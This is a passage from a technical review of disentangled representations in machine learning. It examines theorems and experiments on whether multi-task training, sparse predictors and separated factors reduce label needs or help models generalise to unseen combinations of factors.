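1. Because the readings are noisy, the best possible answer is a probability. It is near 50% when the object lies close to a boundary and near 100% or 0% when it lies far away.
2. For a known amount of noise, each probability therefore corresponds to a distance from the boundary. Say the network's answers imply that the position is 0.5 above its threshold and the sum is 0.7 above its own.
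3. The position must then be 0.5 and the sum 1.7, which makes the size 1.2, although neither question was about size alone.
4. The network computes its answers from its internal code through a weighted sum and an S-shaped function. That function nearly cancels the curve relating distance to probability, so a linear probe can read the size and position from the code.

In general, with t readings and noise of strength σ, the estimate of the factors is (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ[(σ/√t)Φ⁻¹(ŷ) + b], where ŷ holds the network's probabilities, Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution, and C and b hold the directions and offsets of the boundaries. The formula requires at least as many independent questions as factors. With only one question, every combination of size and position along a line would fit the same answer. The formula also requires noise, because without it the answers would be only yes or no and wouldn't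 show the distance to each boundary.

Experiments with small transformers and small recurrent networks, which process readings one after another, agreed with the theory. For two factors, Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear probe on three quarters of the range of values and tested it on the remaining quarter. The probe explained a median of 96% of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97% when it was trained on the whole range. Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than factors. Training one network on two questions in alternation, with a signal indicating the current question, also failed. The network developed a separate solution for each question, and a probe could no longer recover both factors.

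However, individual units in both kinds of network responded to both factors, so the code did not have one number per factor. Vafidis and colleagues count this rotated code as disentangled because they require only that the factors lie along perpendicular directions. It arguably also counts under the symmetry-based definition. In the terms used here, their theorem establishes explicitness and informativeness, but not modularity or compactness.

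This may explain part of what Maziarka and colleagues found. Their ten-task encoders beat the single-task ones on most disentanglement scores. On Shapes3D, for example, the ten-task encoder had a FactorVAE score of 0.59, against an average of 0.27 for the single-task encoders. But MIG, which is higher when a single coordinate captures each factor, never exceeded 0.08, whereas the FactorVAE models the team trained reached 0.27 on dSprites and 0.25 on Shapes3D. The ten-task codes also held far more information about the factors, which alone could have raised their scores.

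Maziarka and colleagues then tested whether disentangled codes help a network learn the ten tasks, but the results were inconclusive. Among the learned codes, those from the plain autoencoder gave the lowest error on Shapes3D and MPI3D, and those from the VAE gave the lowest on dSprites. FactorVAE's codes never gave the lowest error. Giving the network the true factors produced the best results on two data sets but the worst on dSprites. Missing information can't explain the dSprites result, because every task was defined as a function of the true factors.

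### The winner-take-all bottleneck

Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, obtained separate coordinates by restricting the form of the code. Their encoder ends in several groups of units, and in each group the most active unit outputs 1 while the others output 0. The factors must be categories, such as five colours or five shapes. The network predicts the probability of a yes answer to each of many questions, and the log-odds of yes are a weighted sum of those categories.

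Their theorem assumes one group per factor, one unit per category, sufficiently varied questions, and a network that answers all of them perfectly. The network's answers then determine the true categories, and a score for "red", 1 if the object is red and 0 if it isn't, must equal a weighted sum of the winning units. If changing the winner in either of two groups could raise this score from 0 to 1, changing both would raise it to 2, which is impossible, so only one group can affect the score. The number of category combinations that include red also equals the number of winner combinations that include any given unit, so exactly one unit represents red. Blue must belong to the same group, because otherwise some combination of winners would describe an object as both red and blue.

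This restriction rules out a rotation, because mixing the groups would produce values other than 0 and 1. The bottleneck therefore provides a reason for the factors to line up with particular units, which the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues does not. Another theorem, discussed further in the next section, derives separated factors from tasks that each depend on only a few of them.

The proof does not guarantee that training such a network will succeed. With 30 tasks and five factors of five categories each, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and all three recovered the factors. With 15 tasks or fewer, no run did. In a less uniform test, the factors had between three and nine categories each, and every group had ten units. Four of five runs solved all 50 tasks and separated all the factors, though several units sometimes shared a category. The fifth run recovered 28 of the 30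 categories.

Gutheil and colleagues then trained new classifiers on a new task with only 100 samples, one using the winner-take-all code and the other using the raw input. The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Test, after 100 training samples | Raw input | Winner-take-all code |
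|---|---|---|
| New combinations chosen at random | 0.796 | 0.993 |
| A pair of values never seen together | 0.737 | 0.987 |
| The same, with five irrelevant factors added | 0.764 | 0.895 |
| dSprites images, unseen pairs of shape and colour | 0.562 | 0.794 |

The raw-input classifier improved with more data but still did worse than the other classifier. On random new combinations, it scored 0.973 after 4,400 samples, lower than the other classifier's score after 100. On the images, the classifier using the code was nearly perfect after 1,000 samples, while the one using pixels scored 0.938.

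These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of separating the factors. The code came from an encoder already trained on 50 related tasks, while the other classifier was trained from scratch. The new task was also of the same type as the old ones. Its log-odds were a weighted sum of the categories, and any task of this type can be built from 50 sufficiently varied ones. A mixed code from a network trained on the same 50 tasks might have done as well, but the study doesn't include that comparison. The study also describes withholding the unseen pairs only from the new classifier, so the encoder may have been trained on them.

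### Factors that no task uses

The test with irrelevant factors is the most informative about whether a code can be task-free. Gutheil and colleagues added five factors that affected the input but had no bearing on any training task. All five runs still separated the original factors. That is useful if the extra factors are noise, but a problem if someone later needs one of them, because nothing in the training rewards the encoder for keeping it. Vafidis and colleagues likewise conclude that their networks separate only the factors that the tasks cover. Training an encoder on more questions about the colour and shape of the small images would not reward it for keeping position, just as training the colour network did not.

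Training on many tasks therefore supports the claim that a code can serve new tasks that draw on the same factors as the old ones, but not the stronger claim that the code is independent of tasks. This fits Bengio and colleagues' expectation that tasks would share overlapping sets of factors. How general the code is depends on how much the training tasks covered.

Vafidis and colleagues point out that their theorem requires a network to be competent at many tasks, however it learned them. They suggest that self-supervised training, such as filling in image patches or predicting words, might act like training on a very large collection of tasks about the same underlying facts. If so, general-purpose encoders could contain separated factors without being explicitly trained to separate them, probably along directions instead of in single coordinates. The paper's experiments used small networks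 and artificial data with a handful of factors, and it leaves self-supervised learning for future work.

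## Learning a new task from few labels

Unlabelled images are easy to collect, but a person has to look at each one to label it. Researchers hope that disentangled codes will reduce the number of labels a new task needs. With plenty of labels, a linear probe does equally well on the disentangled code of the small images and on a rotated version of that code, so any advantage has to appear when labels are scarce, and whether it does depends on the learner as much as on the code.

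### Learners that cannot gain from separation

Suppose the new task is to tell red objects from blue ones. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each coordinate of its code by a weight and adding the results. Gradient descent can start with every weight at zero and, after each example, add or subtract some multiple of that example's code. If the first example is the large red square at the far left, the weights become a multiple of its code, (1, 1, 2, −2). If that multiple is 1, the red square scores 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. The same square in blue, with the code (1, −1, 2, −2), scores 1 − 1 + 4 + 4 = 8. After one label, the model rates the blue square almost as red as the red one, because the two images differ only in colour.

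In the rotated code, the same two images are (1, 2, 1, −2) and (0, 3, 0, −1), and their scores are again 10 and 8. A rotation doesn't change the dot product of any two codes, so the two models will keep giving the same scores after every further example.

Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, call a learning algorithm rotation invariant if

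ŷ(Ux | XUᵀ, y) = ŷ(x | X, y)

for every orthogonal matrix U, meaning any rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The rows of X are the training inputs, y holds their labels, and ŷ is the prediction for a new input x. Rotating the training inputs and the new input together must leave the prediction the same.

Many common methods meet this condition, including ordinary linear regression, ridge regression (which penalises the sum of the squared weights) and logistic regression trained by gradient descent, even if training stops early. Any neural network trained by gradient descent also meets it if the first layer connects every input to every unit and the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians. The rest of the network can have any form because it receives the input only through the first layer's weighted sums, which do not change.

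A learner of this kind needs exactly as many labels on the disentangled code as on any rotation of it, so aligning the factors with the coordinates does not reduce the number of labels it needs. It could need more labels if the encoder loses a factor or mixes factors in a nonlinear way that no linear model can undo.

### The cost of treating every direction alike

A rotation-invariant learner performs the same on a task and on every rotated version of it, so it can't be especially good at tasks that depend on a single coordinate. Warmuth and colleagues prove this by comparing such a learner with an ideal learner that is given a randomly rotated task but not the rotation. No rotation-invariant learner can do better on the original task than the ideal learner does on the rotated one.

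The simplest case has no noise. There are d inputs, all perpendicular to one another, and each is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is the value of one fixed coordinate. After k training examples, any rotation-invariant learner has an error of at least 1 − k/d, averaged over all d inputs.

If a new input x is perpendicular to all the training inputs, some reflection turns x into −x and leaves the training inputs unchanged. The learner must therefore make the same prediction for x and −x. Their correct labels are opposite, so it can do no better than predict zero for both.

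A learner that considers only single coordinates needs far fewer labels. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining coordinates, because their sign disagrees with the label. About ten examples narrow 1,000 coordinates down to one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After the same ten examples, the rotation-invariant learner's error is still at least 99%. The number of labels needed grows with log d for the single-coordinate learner and with d for the rotation-invariant one. Andrew Ng proved a classification version of this result in 2004 and showed that penalizing the absolute values of the weights removes the rotation invariance.

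Earlier results of this kind applied only when there were fewer than d examples for d coordinates, because ordinary linear regression finds the right coordinate exactly from d noise-free examples. Warmuth and colleagues proved that the gap persists with d or more examples if the labels are noisy. When each of the d inputs appears m times in training and the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance σ², the expected error is at least (d − 1)/d · σ²/(σ² + m). For σ² = 1, reducing this bound to about a tenth takes m = 9, which means 90 examples with ten coordinates and 9,000 with a thousand.

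Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extend the argument to yes-or-no labels, which are closer to what annotators usually provide. In their model, the probability of a yes is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the coordinates, and only s of the d coordinates have nonzero weights. If the training labels were the probabilities themselves, slightly more than d examples would determine the weights exactly. But yes-or-no labels are drawn at random from those probabilities, and this randomness alone brings the gap back. With n labels, the average loss of a rotation-invariant learner exceeds the best possible loss by at least order (d − 1)/n. For a simple learner that isn't rotation invariant, the excess is of order (s log d)/n.

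One simple learner replaces each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and runs gradient descent on u and v. Each weight then changes at a rate proportional to its current size. All weights start small, but those on useful coordinates grow, and grow faster as they get larger. If training stops at the right time, the other weights are still close to zero. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, five of them relevant, and 1,000 labels, this method reached a lower validation error than plain logistic regression.

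To reach a given excess loss, the rotation-invariant learner needs a number of labels proportional to d − 1, while the sparse learner needs one proportional to s log d.

| Coordinates in the code (d) | Coordinates that matter (s) | d − 1 | s log d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 6.9 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 999 | 20.7 | 48 |

The missing constants could easily cancel a ratio of 1.3, and perhaps one of 3.9, but they are much less likely to cancel one of 145. Benchmark codes usually have only ten coordinates, which makes the effect harder to see.

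To benefit from separated factors, a learner has to favour solutions that use few coordinates. Breaking rotation symmetry is not enough. Adam, a version of gradient descent often used to train neural networks, is not rotation invariant because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. But in the sparse regression problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed, Adam and the related method Adagrad moved away from sparse solutions and fitted the noise before the signal.

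### Sparse predictors on separated codes

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) kept the learner fixed and compared different codes, whereas the bounds above compare learners on the same code.

Reading colour from the code of the small images takes the weights (0, 1, 0, 0) if the code is disentangled and (½, −½, ½, −½) if it is rotated. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in both cases. The Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so its penalty is 1 for the disentangled code and 2 for the rotated one. In a code with 1,000 coordinates, spreading colour evenly across all of them would raise the Lasso penalty from 1 to about 32 and leave the ridge penalty at 1.

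Suppose the learned code is Lf(x), where f(x) holds the true factors and L is any invertible matrix. If the weights W are right for the true factors, then WL⁻¹ is right for the learned code, so a predictor fitted without a penalty makes identical predictions from either. This is true whether L only rotates the factors or also stretches them.

Disentanglement can help when the predictor may use only as many coordinates as there are relevant factors. This limit reduces overfitting on both disentangled and mixed codes. It still allows the correct weights on a disentangled code, but on a mixed code the correct weights usually need more coordinates, which leaves an error that more data can't remove.

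Lachapelle and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 factors, in which neighbouring factors had a correlation of 0.9. The label was a weighted sum of some of the factors plus a little noise. The disentangled code was the list of factors, and the entangled code was a random rotation of that list, so both held the same information. The studies of visual reasoning lacked this strict control.

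When only five of the 100 factors affected the labels, the Lasso on the disentangled code explained more than half of the variance in new labels after 25 training examples. The Lasso on the rotated code, and ridge regression on either code, explained almost none. The Lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the disentangled code and needed 150 on the rotated one. Ridge regression performed the same on both codes because rotating the inputs doesn't change its predictions. When 80 of the 100 factors affected the labels, disentangling helped much less.

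Separating the factors can therefore cut the number of labels needed to a third, but in the simulation this required a long code, a task that depends on few factors, and a sparse predictor, meaning one that favors using few inputs. The simulation also had no images or encoder, and the label depended linearly on the factors. With the fewest examples, the Lasso on the rotated code performed worst of the four combinations, so a sparse predictor is a poor choice for someone who doesn't know whether the factors are separated.

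### Separated factors from sparse tasks

The same paper has a theorem that runs in the other direction, from sparse tasks to a disentangled code. One encoder serves many tasks, and the labels of each task depend on weighted sums of a few true factors. Training has to find an encoder with which the predictors fit every task perfectly, while no predictor uses more coordinates than its task has relevant factors. Any such encoder recovers the true factors, up to their order and scale, if five conditions hold:

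- The distribution of the labels determines the weighted sums behind it.
- The factors vary enough that no fixed weighted sum of them is always zero.
- The tasks vary enough that their weights span every direction.
- Among tasks that use the same factors, the weights vary freely and are not confined to a few fixed values or ratios.
- For each factor, the tasks that do not use it between them use all the others.

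The conditions on labels, factors and directions ensure that the code is at worst an invertible linear mixture of the factors. The limit on coordinates then has to rule out the mixtures. For example, a code for the small images might store colour + size and colour − size instead of colour and size. A task about colour alone would then need both coordinates when one should be enough, so the limit excludes this code. The final condition is needed because, if every task used either both colour and size or neither, the mixed code would never need more coordinates than the disentangled code, and nothing would exclude it.

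The freely varying weights matter because a code that mixes the factors can fit a short list of tasks by coincidence. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three factors and three tasks, each of which adds two of the factors with equal weights. They construct a code that thoroughly mixes the factors, yet each task still needs only two of the code's coordinates.

Random tasks meet the final condition fairly easily. With six factors, each relevant to a task with probability one half, a set of 30 random tasks has at most about a 0.5% chance of failing it, according to the paper's bound.

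Unlike the impossibility theorem, this result allows the factors to be correlated and relies on labels to rule out the alternatives. The networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained on many tasks also learned from labels, but they separated the factors only along directions. Here, the limit on coordinates aligns the factors with individual numbers, as the winner-take-all bottleneck did by other means.

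The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and an exact limit that is impractical to impose, so the working version replaces the limit with a Lasso penalty. Lachapelle and colleagues tested it on Shapes3D, using tasks with 50 labelled images each. Each of the six factors was relevant to half of the tasks on average. For suitable penalty strengths, the learned coordinates closely matched the true factors, even when the factors were strongly correlated. A competing method that assumes independent factors did much worse under strong correlation. However, a suitable strength is hard to find without knowing the factors, because a mixed code can predict held-out labels just as well as a separated one.

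Another test of sparse predictors used *mini*ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for learning new classes from few examples. The code had about 16,000 coordinates and each task had at most 25 labelled images, so using fewer coordinates could in principle have greatly reduced the need for labels. But accuracy on new tasks was about the same with roughly 30% sparsity as with no sparsity penalty, and it fell as the predictors became sparser. The penalty therefore reduced the number of coordinates used without reducing the number of labels needed. Nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, so it is unclear whether the code still mixed them or whether recognising a class takes many of them.

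### Twelve thousand encoders

Locatello and colleagues ran the first large test on learned codes in 2019. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six disentangling methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven data sets. For each model, they trained classifiers to recover the true factors from the code, then divided the average accuracy with 100 labels by the average accuracy with 10,000. If disentangled codes need fewer labels, this ratio should rise with the disentanglement score, but they found no reliable rise.

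Accuracy tended to rise with most of the disentanglement scores on every version of dSprites and, less clearly, on Shapes3D. On the other datasets, the link was weak or absent. Locatello and colleagues were unsure whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy or whether the scores partly measure how much information a representation contains.

The test was not well suited to showing the benefit the theory predicts. Every code had ten coordinates, so even with perfect separation the expected saving is at most a few-fold (first row of the table above). One of the two classifiers was logistic regression, which is rotation invariant unless it has a penalty like the Lasso's. The other was gradient-boosted trees, a large collection of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree tests one coordinate at a time against a threshold, so it can use a separated factor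 in a single step but needs many steps to approximate a diagonal boundary. The enlarged 2020 version of the study reports an exception to the negative result for boosted trees on Shapes3D, where codes with higher DCI Disentanglement or MIG kept more of their accuracy with 100 labels. The same was true to some extent on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars. These are isolated cases, but they involve the classifier that should benefit from separated factors.

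The ratio can also be high when the representation is nearly useless. A classifier that gets 30% right with both 100 and 10,000 labels has a perfect ratio. Some of the high ratios in the study arose this way.

### Reasoning puzzles

van Steenkiste and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a harder task. They built puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of human reasoning. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the solver has to pick the right image from six candidates. In every row, one, two or three factors stay constant. If the objects in each of the first two rows share a colour, for example, the missing object must have the colour of the other two in its row. The wrong answers each break the rule in at least one factor, which makes superficial matching unreliable.

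They trained ten reasoning networks on each of their 360 frozen encoders, 3,600 in all. Early in training, networks whose encoders had higher FactorVAE or BetaVAE scores solved more puzzles. (Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to fix flaws in the older BetaVAE score.) DCI Disentanglement was somewhat less predictive and MIG was only weakly predictive, which suggests that modularity mattered more than compactness. Reconstruction error predicted early success much less well than the FactorVAE score. By the end of training, the relationship with disentanglement had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor.

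Networks given the true factors also did well after a few steps of training. Van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that networks need fewer examples to learn from disentangled codes. They offered a plausible reason for the success of the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores. Both scores measure how the code changes when one factor stays fixed and the others vary, and solving the puzzles requires comparing images in the same way.

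Even the early phase used many labels, though. It lasted up to 20,000 training steps with 32 new puzzles each, or up to 640,000 labelled puzzles. The full run used 3.2 million. Because no puzzle had to be repeated, the experiment measured how fast the networks learned from an endless supply, not how well they learned from a small fixed set.

van Steenkiste and colleagues also warned about an older finding, that codes with higher disentanglement scores make single factors easier to classify. The scores might partly capture explicitness, they noted, and explicitness could be what helps. Their own result is open to the same doubt.

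### A rival that does not separate factors

In 2024, Nai, Wen and colleagues followed up that doubt in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They trained 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 encoders with BYOL, a self-supervised method. BYOL makes two altered copies of an image and trains the encoder so that the code of one copy predicts the code of the other. This training does not encourage the encoder to give each factor its own coordinate. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder, five of them WReNs, the type van Steenkiste and colleagues used, and five transformers. The resulting 7,200 networks were each trained on 320,000 puzzles.

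The table shows the best encoder of each kind. MED is a disentanglement score that allows comparison between codes of different lengths.

| Puzzle images | Reasoning network | Accuracy, VAE | Accuracy, BYOL | MED, VAE | MED, BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | WReN | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Shapes3D | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Modified dSprites | WReN | 68.7% | 72.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
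| Modified dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Each accuracy is an average over five networks, with standard deviations from about one to seven percentage points. BYOL's lead on Shapes3D is therefore not conclusive, but the VAEs show no advantage from being far more disentangled. Learning wasn't faster with the VAEs either. With WReN on Shapes3D, the BYOL encoder led at first, the VAE caught up, and BYOL finished ahead. With transformers, accuracy rose faster on the BYOL code and ended at about the same level as on the VAE code.

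On these puzzles, a general-purpose self-supervised encoder needed no more labels than encoders designed to produce disentangled representations.

Across all the encoders, the best predictor of success was how accurately a linear model could recover the true factors from the code. For VAEs on Shapes3D with WReN, the rank correlation between this linear-probe accuracy and puzzle accuracy was 0.91 after 5,000 training steps, compared with 0.62 for the FactorVAE score and 0.04 for MIG. (A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the encoders in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) Among BYOL encoders, most disentanglement scores correlated negatively with success. Nai and colleagues argue that earlier work missed the linear probe's importance because it underestimated the probe's accuracy.

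They then asked whether disentanglement helps when probe accuracy is equal. For each VAE, they found the five others with the closest probe accuracy and subtracted the average disentanglement score of those five from its own. The difference shows whether a VAE is more or less disentangled than others whose factors are about as easy to read. The table shows rank correlations with puzzle accuracy, again for WReN on Shapes3D.

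| Score | 1,000 steps, original | 1,000 steps, adjusted | 10,000 steps, original | 10,000 steps, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| DCI Disentanglement | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

After 10,000 steps, the advantage of disentanglement has almost disappeared. Nai and colleagues conclude that the linear probe accounts for the benefits others had credited to disentanglement, except for a slight advantage at the start.

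That exception matters more than the paper suggests. The claim is that separation helps when labels are few, and the adjusted correlations are largest at the smallest number of labels. At 1,000 steps MIG keeps most of its original correlation, even though it measures the one-coordinate code that the paper calls unnecessary. The effect is small, and by 2,000 steps the adjusted correlation for MIG has dropped to 0.09. But even 1,000 steps means 32,000 puzzles, and the study has no results for the hundreds of labels a practical user might have.

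### What a linear probe measures

Nai and colleagues call the accuracy of their linear probe "informativeness". In the terms used here, this accuracy also measures explicitness, because a linear probe would do badly on a code that holds every factor in a tangled, nonlinear form. They acknowledge that high accuracy requires the code to represent the information explicitly.

Suppose that training a VAE to separate its factors also makes them easier to read linearly, and that this speeds up learning on the puzzles. Disentangling would then be a real cause of the improvement. But comparing only encoders with equal probe accuracy would hide that improvement, just as comparing only people with equal blood pressure would hide the benefit of a drug that works by lowering it. The analysis therefore can't distinguish this case from one in which disentanglement scores happen to be higher for codes that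 are easier to read.

The BYOL results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the adjustment. They show that a code can support fast learning on these puzzles without one factor per coordinate. BYOL differs from a VAE in many other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the code is arranged, but it does refute the claim that aligned coordinates are necessary. It doesn't count against explicitness, which Ridgeway and Mozer included in disentanglement. Under their definition, the study supports the explicitness part of disentanglement but is evidence against the need for aligned coordinates.

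The rotation argument predicts roughly this pattern. A rotated code has the same linear-probe accuracy as the original but can have a MIG of zero. A reasoning network will learn equally fast from either code if it begins with a fully connected layer and is trained by plain gradient descent from symmetric starting weights. The puzzles are also not sparse, because the factors that stay constant differ between puzzles and the network has to check all of them. So neither puzzle study tested separation under the conditions in which Lachapelle and colleagues found a large saving in labels.

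### Results with one hundred labels

Newer encoders separate factors much better than the VAEs in these studies. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives an image generator 20 short vectors, one for each potential factor. The generator learns to change random noise smoothly into an image, and a penalty discourages different vectors from controlling the same part of that change. On Shapes3D, its DCI Disentanglement score was 0.977, while FactorVAE scored about 0.61 in the same comparison.

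Chi and colleagues trained boosted trees to recover the factors from their own method's code and from the codes of four diffusion-based methods, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each method, they report accuracy with 100 labels as a share of accuracy with 10,000.

| Method | Shapes3D, DCI | Shapes3D, accuracy kept | MPI3D, DCI | MPI3D, accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 73.2% | 0.337 | 70.0% |
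| FDAE | 0.917 | 74.6% | 0.528 | 74.5% |
| EncDiff | 0.969 | 77.2% | 0.685 | 70.1% |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 86.3% | 0.627 | 75.7% |
| Flow matching | 0.977 | 89.0% | 0.710 | 75.9% |

The MPI3D images here are simple computer renderings, not photographs of the robot arm. On both data sets, the most disentangled code kept the most accuracy and the least disentangled code kept the least. One would hope for this result with trees, because they can exploit aligned coordinates.

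The pattern is less consistent in the middle of the table. EncDiff was more disentangled than DyGA on both data sets but kept less of its accuracy, by nine percentage points on Shapes3D. On MPI3D, it also kept less than FDAE, whose DCI score was much lower. Flow matching led DyGA on MPI3D by only 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the variation between runs. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only five methods and they differ in much besides their disentanglement.

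Chi and colleagues give no absolute accuracies, so the measure has the same weakness as the ratio of Locatello and colleagues. A method could score well by keeping a large share of a low accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the result of Chi and colleagues' own code on Shapes3D, because the code made that dataset's factors almost perfectly predictable, but they report no such figure for the other methods.

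Researchers could test this more directly with little extra work. They could rotate each learned code at random, train the same trees on the original and rotated versions with 100 labels, and compare the absolute accuracies. Any difference would come from the alignment of the coordinates. Lachapelle and colleagues made that comparison with simulated factors, but none of the four studies of learned codes did. Those four studies tested codes that separate an object's properties. The label savings reported for codes that separate whole objects come from different experiments, discussed later.

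## Recognising and generating unseen combinations of known factors

Most of the label experiments drew their training and test images from the same mix of factor values. A harder test withholds some combinations from training. If a model has separated shape from colour and was trained on images that include red triangles and blue squares, it should be able to handle a blue triangle, because it already has codes for "blue" and "triangle". That ability would be useful because few training sets contain every combination.

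Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) make the argument with probabilities in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*. Suppose the training data contains blue objects and triangles but no blue triangles, so that p(blue) and p(triangle) are above zero but p(blue, triangle) is zero. A model that learns the joint distribution q(colour, shape) will give blue triangles a probability near zero, whereas a model that learns q(colour) and q(shape) separately will give them q(blue) × q(triangle), which is above zero.

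A model needs to train on more than red triangles and blue squares to handle unseen combinations of colour and shape, because in those images the two always change together and nothing shows that they are separate factors. Experiments therefore keep most combinations in the training data and withhold a few, and the results depend heavily on which ones are withheld.

### Early successes

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained VAEs on about 55% of the dSprites images. This subset contained all six sizes and all three shapes but lacked some combinations, such as small squares in any position or rotation. Each pair of test images came from the withheld combinations and differed in one factor. A linear classifier used the change in the VAE's code to predict whether that factor was size, rotation, horizontal position or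 vertical position. It did well when β, which controls the pressure to disentangle, was 4, and significantly worse when β was 0, which removes that pressure.

This test is lenient because shape was not among the four possible answers. An encoder that encoded every small square as a small oval could still pass, as long as its position coordinate changed when the object moved.

In *Structured Disentangled Representations*, Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018) removed combinations such as thick 7s or narrow 0s from the MNIST digits and retrained their disentangling VAE on the rest. It could still reconstruct the missing kinds of digit. They showed this with example images and histograms but gave no scores, and they did not run the same test on an entangled model. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an entangled VAE might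 have done just as well. They had a similar reservation about a later model by Higgins and colleagues, which could draw a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling even though its training images never combined those colours.

### One missing combination or a whole missing range

Montero and colleagues varied how much data they withheld from training and how disentangled the models were. In their easiest test, they divided the range of each of the five dSprites factors into three parts, which gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks of similar images, and removed one block. The removed block contained small ellipses in the bottom right corner, rotated between 120 and 240 degrees. The training set still contained close neighbours of every missing image, such as a slightly larger ellipse in the same corner.

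A harder test excluded from training every image with a square in the right half, whatever the square's size, rotation or vertical position. These images make up about a sixth of the data set. The training data still included squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right. Two variants, one excluding all large squares and the other all squares rotated by more than 90 degrees, gave very similar results.

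The models were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with several penalty strengths. All of them could reconstruct the missing block of ellipses, though with β at 12, small ellipses came out as circles. The entangled models tended to do slightly better. None of the models, however disentangled, could reconstruct squares on the right. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

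When one block of combinations is missing from training, success is weak evidence that a model recombines factors, because it could also succeed by interpolating between near neighbours. When a whole range is missing, such as all squares on the right, the nearest training images have either the wrong shape or the wrong position.

### Encoder errors and decoder errors

When a model reconstructs a square on the right badly, the error could come from the encoder or the decoder. The encoder may give the square the wrong code, perhaps that of an ellipse on the right, which the decoder then draws correctly. Or the encoder may correctly output "square" and "right", but the decoder, which never had to draw that pair in training, draws something else.

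Montero and colleagues found both. In the 2021 study, they removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values. The decoder's overall error was lower than the complete models', but it still could not draw squares on the right.

Testing the encoder required codes that were more disentangled than ordinary VAEs provide. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, obtained them with a composition task. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "take the shape from the second image". It encodes both images as z₁ and z₂ and combines the codes as

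z = (1 − c) ⊙ z₁ + c ⊙ z₂,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, and c is close to 1 for the coordinates to replace and close to 0 elsewhere. The decoder then has to draw the combined object. Swapping coordinates works well only if shape has coordinates of its own, so the task strongly encourages disentanglement. The typical models that they examined scored above 0.95 on DCI Disentanglement.

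These models still failed on squares on the right. They usually got the position right and the shape wrong, and the codes of the withheld squares overlapped with codes from the training images. A VAE with an almost perfect disentanglement score of 0.999999 had a reconstruction error of 7.5 on training images and 367 on the withheld squares. For a VAE with a score of 0.88, the error rose less, from 8.4 to 183.

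In two further tests, Montero and colleagues found that encoders failed on the withheld combinations even when the decoder could not explain the failure. In one, they trained encoders directly on the true factor values, so that each output had to represent one factor. In the other, they froze the decoder of a model trained on all the images and retrained only the encoder, with the squares withheld.

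A disentanglement score computed on training images can't detect this failure. Two encoders could produce identical codes for every training image, and so have the same training error and the same score, while one encodes squares on the right correctly and the other encodes them as ellipses. Only the built-in biases of the network and its training method determine which encoder training produces, and in these experiments they led to the wrong one.

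### Factors that share pixels

The same kinds of model succeeded on some other combinations, even with a whole range missing from the training data. The table shows results for Wasserstein autoencoders, which are related to the VAE but constrain the distribution of codes only over the data set as a whole.

| Images | Withheld combination | DCI Disentanglement | Error, training images | Error, withheld images |
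|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares in the right half | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D | Blue or purple pill-shaped objects | 0.97 | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| Shapes3D | Some floor colours with some wall colours | 0.95 | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the arm's range on one axis | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

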